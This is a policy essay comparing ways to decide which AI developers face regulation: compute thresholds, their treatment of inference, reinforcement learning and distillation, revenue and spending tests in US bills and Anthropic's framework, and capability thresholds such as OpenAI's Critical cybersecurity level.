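Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. Ansari presents this hundredfold reduction as a possibility, without measurements. If it were typical, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute specified in the American threshold could be as capable as one trained at the threshold, provided that somebody paid for the extra inference.

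Adding inference to the legal total wouldn't solve the problem. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates. Attempting one question a hundred times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take 8.1 × 10^17 operations, and about 47 million such questions would equal the model's training compute. One user could therefore get much better answers from a model while barely changing its total. A popular chatbot that answers billions of easy questions would accumulate a large total without becoming more capable.

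Ansari writes that the thresholds in the AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code exclude inference compute. The three state laws also count only training compute.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, but its purpose is training. California's SB 53 expressly counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, which leaves more room for argument.

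Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, propose counting all computation that contributes directly to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. Under this rule, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would presumably count. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it gives their own views, not the Commission's. Heim, one of the four authors, and Koessler had argued a year earlier for counting only pre-training, partly to spare developers repeated measurement. Erben and colleagues say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before models trained for reasoning became common.

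How a developer measures its compute also matters more than it used to. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models describe one approach based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture. The usual formula, six operations per parameter per token, is architecture-based. It fits a single pass through a body of text, but it leaves out the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning unless the developer adds them separately. A hardware-based count, using chips, hours and average utilization, would include those attempts.

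The company that does the later training may also not be the one that built the model. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the resources used to build the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify that model, which is more than the threshold for a new model, without triggering this rule.

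Some drafters of international agreements have instead proposed separate limits for training and post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight AI treaty proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One, led by Scher, would prohibit training that uses more than 10^24 operations in total and post-training that uses more than 10^23. A separate limit on post-training makes sense if a developer can make a capable model dangerous with comparatively little further training.

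OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore put the less capable one first.

A defender of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to separate models into two groups. Training GPT-4 took about twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so both later models are probably above it too. A threshold near 10^26 would be more of a problem, because it could cover the weaker model but miss the stronger one. OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to tell whether this happened.

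### Models that learn from stronger models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a cheaper model from a capable one, such as pruning, which removes parts of the network, and quantization, which stores its parameters with less precision. The smaller model reproduces much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

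The amount of compute attributed to a student model depends on where the count starts. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, all generated by Llama 3.1 405B.

| What the developer counts | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | No |
| The above, and generating the trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10^23 | No |
| The above, and training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

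Generating the training text takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student, so counting it, as the AI Act's reference to synthetic data suggests, greatly raises the student's total. The total is still below the European threshold. Adding the teacher's training would put the student over the threshold, but the same rule would also include every small model that learned from a large one, even a bot that can do little beyond customer service. A student learns only some of its teacher's abilities, and none of the three compute totals shows which ones.

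According to the Center, New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and included a compute-cost threshold of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. This simplifies compliance for companies covered in both states, but it leaves New York without a specific provision for models distilled from dangerous ones.

### A fixed threshold errs in both directions

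Developers' budgets grow while their methods improve, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

In 2023, no existing model had been trained with as much as 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed that figure in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that, if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models at the time of writing. A 10^26 model would then have about a thousandth of the largest models' training compute.

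A compute threshold is useful only if regulators have time to examine the models above it, and they may not. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU unit that evaluates such models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin that summer. If 40 models were over the threshold, the unit would have less than one person for each.

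A fixed threshold leaves out increasingly capable models. In 2024, the European threshold already left out DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with a third as much compute as the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 2023 model trained at the threshold about 25 months later with a tenth of the compute.

The Center describes the growing number of regulated models as a tax on developers whose models pose "nothing resembling catastrophic risk". That may be right, but ranking low in training compute doesn't prove that a model is low-risk. Because training methods improve, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be more capable than Grok 3, the first model known to pass that threshold. If Grok 3 deserved scrutiny for its capabilities, so does the later model, even if 200 others are also above the threshold. The case for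 examining the later model is much weaker if the reason for scrutinizing Grok 3 was that it was new and nobody understood it.

### Hooker's critique and the case for revision

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarizes it, she argues that the relation between training compute and risk changes over time, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Thresholds also don't account for how people run and use a model after training.

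In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), written for policymakers, Cohere argues that the evidence connecting training compute to harm is weak. The evidence is good for some thresholds in other fields, such as the one doctors use for low birth weight and the one aviation authorities use for the risk that an aircraft will hit an obstacle near an airport. Cohere fears that developers will focus on staying below the compute threshold, regulators will examine the wrong models, and safety researchers will neglect harms that are already happening.

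Cohere sells models and would bear some of the cost of regulation, but its evidence can be checked. It cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. However, training compute also depends on the amount of data. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, which means they used about 7.2 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 operations respectively. The smaller model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's point, but much less strongly than the difference in size suggests. Both models are also well below 10^25 operations, so the comparison shows that compute is a loose guide to capability, but not that either legal threshold misclassifies a model.

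Cohere also objected in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That was already doubtful for the European threshold, since outsiders estimated that GPT-4 exceeded it. Two years later, the Center for Data Innovation objected that too many models would soon be covered.

The usual reply to Hooker is that thresholds should change as the relation between training compute and risk changes. Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still regard compute as the best proxy available before release. Ansari similarly would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add rules for how companies run their models. Cohere's recommendations are similar and include thresholds that change over time, a clearer method for counting operations, and other measures used alongside compute or in place of it.

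Revising a compute threshold works well when a change affects every developer equally. If everyone needs a third as much compute for the same capability, the ranking of models stays the same, and cutting the threshold to a third restores its old meaning. Revision works badly when developers improve by different amounts. Suppose one company uses reinforcement learning and long reasoning to make its model as capable as if it had used 30 times the compute, while another adds nothing. A threshold low enough to cover the first company's model will also cover many weak ones.

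Hooker's argument is strongest on this second kind of change, and moving the threshold doesn't answer it. Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation all seem likely to widen the differences in risk between models with equal training compute, but nobody outside the companies can yet measure by how much. Until somebody can, the case for keeping compute as a trigger depends on its being an easy first screen and on having some other way to reach the models it misses.

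### Up or down?

Those who want to revise a threshold disagree on whether to raise or lower it. *The Closing Window* concludes that better training methods require a lower threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The same facts can support either lowering or raising a compute threshold. Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 in 2023, training methods become three times as efficient each year, and the compute used for leading models grows fourfold each year. To cover every model at least as capable as one trained at the threshold in 2023, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026. To keep the threshold at the same fraction of the leading models' compute, they would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10^26, about 1,700 times the lower figure.

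The lower threshold suits dangers from a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The ability is just as dangerous in the hundredth model as in the first, and by then more people can probably get hold of it. But a low threshold covers many models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 operations, and The Stack reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and another 126 that might qualify. Examining each one thoroughly would defeat the purpose of using a threshold as a filter.

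A higher threshold suits a search for unfamiliar dangers. Erben and colleagues want regulators to use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because as methods improve, it gets harder to tie an amount of compute to a level of capability. If regulators have tested a generation of models and found little to worry about, or if people have learned to defend themselves against what those models can do, regulators can reasonably move on to the next generation. But if the tests found a serious danger, raising the threshold would exempt the models that pose it.

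European law leans towards the higher figure because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a standard that rises as those models improve. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice said this definition was why they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties.

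Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would exempt models such as Llama 3.1 405B and match the American states' threshold. It wouldn't fully offset the growth in training compute since lawmakers chose 10^25 almost three years ago, because a tenfold increase covers only about 20 months of that growth.

### Ways to move a threshold

California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of its definitions, but the 10^26 threshold is written into the statute, so reviewers who find it out of date can only recommend a new one for legislators to pass. This gives developers plenty of warning, but the threshold could stay in place for years even if everyone agrees that it should change.

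The European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" amend them by delegated act "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. (A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers granted in a law, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.) The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but it contains no formula or deadline and doesn't specify whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability below the threshold, which could justify lowering it, while cheaper computing brings more developers above it, which could justify raising it.

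The Commission has considered using this power. An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The amendments that took effect in July delayed many of the Act's other duties but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

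Bertuzzi describes the difficulty as reconciling adaptability with legal predictability. A company may plan a training run a year or more ahead and wants to know which duties will apply when the run finishes. Lawmakers could publish a schedule for raising the threshold, for example quadrupling it every year. Developers could plan around that, but the schedule would be wrong as soon as growth in training compute sped up or slowed down.

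A relative threshold covers every model trained with at least a set share, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far, so it rises when a larger run takes place. If all developers increase their training compute at about the same pace, the number of models above the threshold stays roughly constant. If developers stop building larger models, the threshold stops rising. A relative threshold is therefore much better than a fixed one for monitoring a small leading group.

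A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far makes each developer's duties depend on its competitors, and one exceptionally large run could exempt almost every other developer. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. The rules then apply to a company that trains a model with 6 × 10^25. If a rival completes a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the first company's duties end, although its model is just as dangerous as before.

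The regulator also has to know how large the biggest training run was, and its developer may want to keep that secret. The regulator could collect the figures confidentially, announce the threshold once a year and apply it to models whose training starts the following year. Developers would then know which rules would apply before they committed their money, and a rival's run wouldn't change their duties partway through training.

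Brundage and colleagues use a definition of frontier AI whose one-year limit applies the same idea to capability. If leading developers' compute grows fourfold a year and their methods improve threefold, a one-year lag equals about a twelvefold difference in compute at constant efficiency. Comparing capabilities directly would also cover a distilled model that performs as well as its teacher but was trained with too little compute to meet a relative compute threshold.

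Both kinds of relative rule eventually stop covering older models simply because newer ones have overtaken them. A model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a competitor releases a better one, so lawmakers who choose a relative threshold would need a separate way to keep such a model under supervision.

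## Spending, revenue and investment thresholds

Better training methods reduce the computing operations a developer needs to reach a given capability, but they haven't reduced what the leading developers spend. This is one reason lawmakers now count money as well as operations. They can use three measures, which are easy to confuse. The cost of a training run indicates the resources needed to build a particular model. A developer's revenue or research budget mostly indicates whether the company can afford to comply with a rule. Total investment in the industry shows how much investors and lenders could lose if AI earns less than they expect.

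### The cost of a training run

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the bill would eventually cover far more than the leading models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts that legislators responded by also requiring that the computing cost at least $100 million.

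A high cost threshold spares small companies without a separate exemption. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, makes this point about the most compute-intensive models, which cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Measured in operations, though, a fixed cost threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of an operation then fell by 30% a year, the same sum would buy about 4.2 × 10^26 three years later. Like any rising threshold, this exempts later models that are as dangerous as earlier ones it covered. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a $100 million model after three years for about $1.3 million.

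Cost is also hard to measure consistently. A developer that rents chips has a bill, but one that owns its data centre has to decide how much of the cost of the building, chips and electricity to assign to a single training run. Two companies could train identical models and report different costs because one negotiated a discount. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes monetary cost as difficult to calibrate across developers, and favours training compute if a law has to use a measure of this kind.

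### From cost to revenue in state law

New York replaced its $100 million compute-cost test with California's wording, which places the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same figure.

In all three states, revenue only determines which duties apply to developers that have already crossed the 10^26 threshold. A company with a model above the threshold but hardly any revenue still has the lighter reporting duties.

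SB 53, the bill that became California's law, originally set its revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Its backers raised the threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns about regulatory burden, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply with a rule. Suppose writing a safety framework and paying auditors costs $5 million a year, whatever the developer's size. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $50 million. US labour law uses revenue in a similar way, exempting businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping.

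A company's size can also indicate how much harm it could cause. US law subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to closer scrutiny because the failure of a very large bank can spread losses through the financial system. AI revenue is more loosely linked to potential harm, since a model with many paying customers can harm more people when it fails. But a company earns revenue only after it starts selling. A laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own use may earn nothing from it, and a company that gives its model away may have millions of users and little income.

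### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that lawmakers should target the company itself. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending lets a regulator know who is covered before the money is spent, which a revenue test cannot do.

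One argument for spending thresholds is that they can cover models that compute thresholds miss. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it was far smaller and almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A test based on OpenAI's total spending would cover o1-mini without anyone having to count its operations. It would also cover a system of hundreds of small models working together, each far below the compute threshold.

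A spending test also avoids some awkward questions about what counts as training. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated computation count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, is running it a form of training? If a regulated model discovers a much better design, and the developer uses that design to train a small model below the threshold, should the law cover the small model too? Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers can answer such questions, but they worry that different states will answer them differently and that companies will exploit any remaining loopholes.

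Some of the hazards they describe don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal an algorithm that makes training much cheaper. An employee could sabotage the systems that a developer relies on for safety. A company might own a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

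Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. US regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier when the manufacturer changes its procedures. Mismanagement at a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the whole bank. A widely used AI system also needs constant supervision, because people keep finding new ways to get around its safeguards or feed it malicious instructions.

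The comparison fits a model that customers use through the developer's own service, but it fits a downloadable model much less well because the developer cannot monitor or repair copies once people have downloaded them.

The argument about stolen secrets and sabotage shows that the duties should cover the whole company, but lawmakers could do this without a spending threshold by imposing the duties on any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this option. The case for using spending as the proxy depends on o1-mini, the difficulty of counting operations, and their expectation that the list of big spenders will change more slowly than the technology.

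### The case against using company size

*The California Report* advises against generic thresholds based on the developer. Small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models; the report's example is DeepSeek. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A threshold based on the whole business could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

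A fairly simple solution to the second problem is to count only money connected with AI. A test of AI research spending would then exclude a retailer's grocery sales. But this doesn't solve the DeepSeek problem. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 would have cost a few million dollars. Staff, experiments and failed attempts cost more, but a capable follower can still spend well below $1 billion a year.

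Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to concentrate on new kinds of risk, which they expect to appear first at the five to ten US companies with the most advanced systems. Officials have little technical expertise to spare, so they should use it on those companies. On this view, by the time a developer that spends less catches up, the regulator has already learned about the danger from the leading companies.

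That knowledge places no duty on the lower-spending developer, though, so a $1 billion threshold would help officials discover a danger but do almost nothing to contain it.

*The California Report* recommends choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose, such as headcount or revenue to protect start-ups, test results to address misuse, and the number of users to address large-scale disruption. By that standard, revenue is a reasonable basis for exempting start-ups from paperwork, but a poor one for judging on its own whether a developer might be dangerous.

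### The federal proposals of 2026

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would cover frontier-model developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year and reserve the heavier duties for those with more than $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the $50 million threshold as a change from the state laws, which have no revenue test for their basic duties.

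The following month, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which adds research spending. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a different combination in its Advanced AI Framework.

| Proposal | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
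| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue **or** over $1 billion in AI research spending, per year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | No test | Over $1 billion in AI research spending, last year or planned for this year |

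The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold covers 36 months, while the other two proposals use $1 billion a year. Spread evenly, the Act's threshold is about $333 million a year, and its $50 million revenue test is less than $17 million a year.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes what the bill would require of developers in each tier. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit. A very large developer would have to retain a licensed outside organization to assess its risks continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

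The bill's financial thresholds determine how much scrutiny a developer gets, but not whether the government can suspend its models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any developer's model above 10^26 operations after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore uses its proxies mainly as a filter, and requires evidence about a particular model before the Secretary can suspend it.

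Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said it counts research investment so that the law focuses on the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leaves smaller innovators alone. His statement was published with *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office.

Accounting rules could determine which developers are in that handful. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion for training chips that it expects to last five years. Its accounts might show an expense of $600 million a year, but the FRONTIER Act counts the amount paid regardless of accounting treatment, so the purchase alone would exceed $1 billion. A draft statute by Ball instead counts spending recognized under standard accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. Under that wording, a data centre used 60% for research might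 count in full, while one used 40% might not count at all.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute and money thresholds, but not lower them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the official's duty to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to consider advances in algorithms. Better algorithms may let a developer that spends less than the threshold build a dangerous model. The official would then have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

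### Sacks and the 10^25 threshold

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to Anthropic's lower compute threshold. On 30 November 2026 he argued that a cutoff of 10^25 operations would burden smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many. Established companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than smaller rivals, so he thinks the rules could help the companies that ask for them.

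Whether he is right depends on how the tests combine. Anthropic (2026) writes that a developer must meet "both of the following criteria". The first is a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. The second is either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $20 million and spends $80 million on research would exceed the compute threshold but fall below the revenue and spending thresholds. It would therefore have no duties under Anthropic's framework. If exceeding either the compute threshold or a financial threshold were enough, the start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI, and Sacks's objection would be strong.

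In EconoTimes' account, Sacks discusses the operation count but not the money tests. Anthropic had already defended thresholds in arguments about state law. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in annual revenue. When Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, co-founder Jack Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

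The joint test resolves the complaint about small companies, but not everything Sacks objects to. Choosing 10^25 instead of 10^26 still matters for companies that exceed one of the money thresholds and whose largest model falls between the two figures. These companies can afford to comply but are behind the leaders. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that in September Sacks told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending they needed outside evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier."

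He has a point if regulators are looking for unfamiliar dangers, but a company with a hundredth of the leaders' compute may still pose a known one. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need fewer operations over time and suggests a capability threshold might then make more sense. Sacks's argument about small firms applies much better to the EU's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10^25 operations and no revenue test.

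Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill. Politico reported on it in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* included Anthropic's statement that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' law firm briefing, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), bases its description of who would be covered on the framework, not on the bill's own definitions. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas that leaves some of them out, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill probably keeps the joint test, but the framework's wording alone is not enough to establish what the bill requires.

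People who agree on which companies to cover still disagree on how to regulate them. Ramakrishnan, whose sample law uses the same threshold of $1 billion in research spending, called Anthropic's bill "astonishingly bad" in a post quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill was reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials less power to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency.

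### Four companies under four rules

The four companies below and their figures are invented to show how these rules differ. Each company's AI development spending equals its AI research budget.

- An established laboratory has trained a model with 10^27 operations. It earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends $12 billion on research.
- A well-funded start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has no revenue, and has spent $1.2 billion in each of the past two years.
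- A foreign developer has released a model for free download, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. It earns $60 million a year from AI and spends $400 million.
- A retailer earns $50 billion a year, none of it from AI. Its small AI unit spends $200 million a year and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
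|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | Heavier duties | Very large tier | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up without revenue | Lighter duties | Lightest tier | Covered | Covered |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with a small AI unit | Heavier duties | Lightest tier | Not covered | Not covered |

Every rule covers the established laboratory, so the choice of proxy hardly matters for the companies that dominate the debate.

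The start-up has spent $2.4 billion and trained a model above the American compute threshold, yet the FRONTIER Act would not require it to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The bill's definition of a large developer requires both revenue and spending, and the start-up has no revenue. The June draft would not have covered the start-up at all. A company could spend years developing a very capable system before selling anything, and it would face the least scrutiny under these rules during that time.

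The state laws treat the retailer as a large developer because they count all its revenue, including grocery sales. This is the mistake *The California Report* warned about. The FRONTIER Act avoids it because the retailer's AI unit has spent only $600 million in 36 months.

Changing the FRONTIER Act's "and" to "or" would put the start-up in the large tier, but also the retailer. Dropping the revenue condition and keeping the spending one would classify both companies more sensibly. The cost would fall on start-ups that have raised at least $1 billion, and these could presumably afford an audit.

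None of the four rules covers the foreign developer, although the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk. Suppose its next model uses 2 × 10^26 operations and its budget stays the same. The FRONTIER Act would then classify it as a large developer, because $400 million a year comes to $1.2 billion over 36 months. The state laws would impose their lighter duties, and Anthropic's framework would still not cover it. Even where a rule applies, an American regulator may struggle to enforce it against a company with no American offices, and cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

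The federal definition would matter more if it displaced the state ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its summary. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the June draft could also have overridden all three.

### Investment across the industry

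Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. Capital spending is what a company pays for things it expects to use for years, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them.

Spending can grow this fast because companies expect demand to grow too, but they may be wrong. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years and borrows half the money at 6%. In the first year, it has to earn $20 billion to recover its share of the chips' cost and another $3 billion for interest, before paying for electricity or staff. If customers bring in only $15 billion, the company loses at least $8 billion that year. It can't wait long for demand to pick up, because chips age much faster than railways or power stations.

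Shareholders bear the loss if the company spent past profits, but if it borrowed, a large enough loss also reaches lenders and can spread from them to borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. Bank supervisors watch credit for this reason, and an investment boom worries them more when it is funded by debt. The $725 billion figure doesn't separate borrowed money from other funding, so regulators would need other figures to use it even as a financial warning.

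The total is almost useless as a guide to what AI models can do. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the four companies planned to spend, so the first model with some dangerous ability could appear without any visible change in the total. The same chips can be used to train one enormous model or a thousand small ones, or to answer customers' questions. A rise in chip prices also increases spending without adding any computing power. And because the four companies build data centres for others too, their spending doesn't show whose models the chips will train.

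Capital spending has similar problems as a legal threshold for individual companies. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested, for example, a threshold of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Capital spending alone could put a company over that threshold, even if it built data centres to rent out and never trained a model. Anthropic's 2026 framework counts research spending but not capital spending.

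Investment and capability can move in opposite directions. If the AI boom ended in a crash, companies would cancel new data centres, but the chips they had already bought would still work. Bankrupt owners or their creditors might rent those chips out cheaply, so more developers could afford to train a powerful model even as total investment collapsed.

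## Capability tests as triggers

A capability test measures what a model can do rather than the compute or money used to build it. The result is closer to the hazard than an operation count, and it can reveal dangerous capabilities in a distilled model trained with little compute. But it is still a proxy. Breaking into 20 practice systems in a laboratory harms nobody, and the score doesn't show who will use the model or what they will attack. The regulator also has to wait until there is a model to test, and the result can vary several-fold with the tester's choices.

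According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will handle severe risks. The Forum, an industry body, regards them as a compromise that is more closely linked to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

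### Capability and risk thresholds

A capability threshold specifies a task and a level of performance, and a duty begins when a model reaches that level. The threshold applies regardless of safeguards, because the aim is to find out what the model could do if they failed. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A risk threshold limits the expected harm, which also depends on the safeguards, on how many people can use the model and on what they do with it. For one kind of misuse, a simplified estimate is

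extra harm = attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × increase in success rate × harm per success.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital networks, and a certain model would raise their success rate from 1% without AI to 5%. If nothing stops them from using the model, it adds 40 break-ins a year. If safeguards turn away 90% of them, and those people carry on without AI, it adds 4. If the developer offers the model as a free download and attackers remove the safeguards, it adds 40 again.

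The model's capability is the same in every case, so a capability threshold set at a 3-point increase in the success rate would apply to all of them. A risk threshold of 10 extra break-ins a year would allow only the release with working safeguards. The risk threshold works better here, but applying it requires estimating the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards, and both can change after release.

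Some developers instead start by writing out scenarios that would end in a catastrophe, then test whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. A model that only repeats what an attacker could find in a textbook would not meet that standard.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a capability threshold to determine when a model needs safeguards, and a judgement about the remaining risk to determine whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the "High" level, and also during development at the "Critical" level, even if it has no plans to release the model.

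A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to do so.

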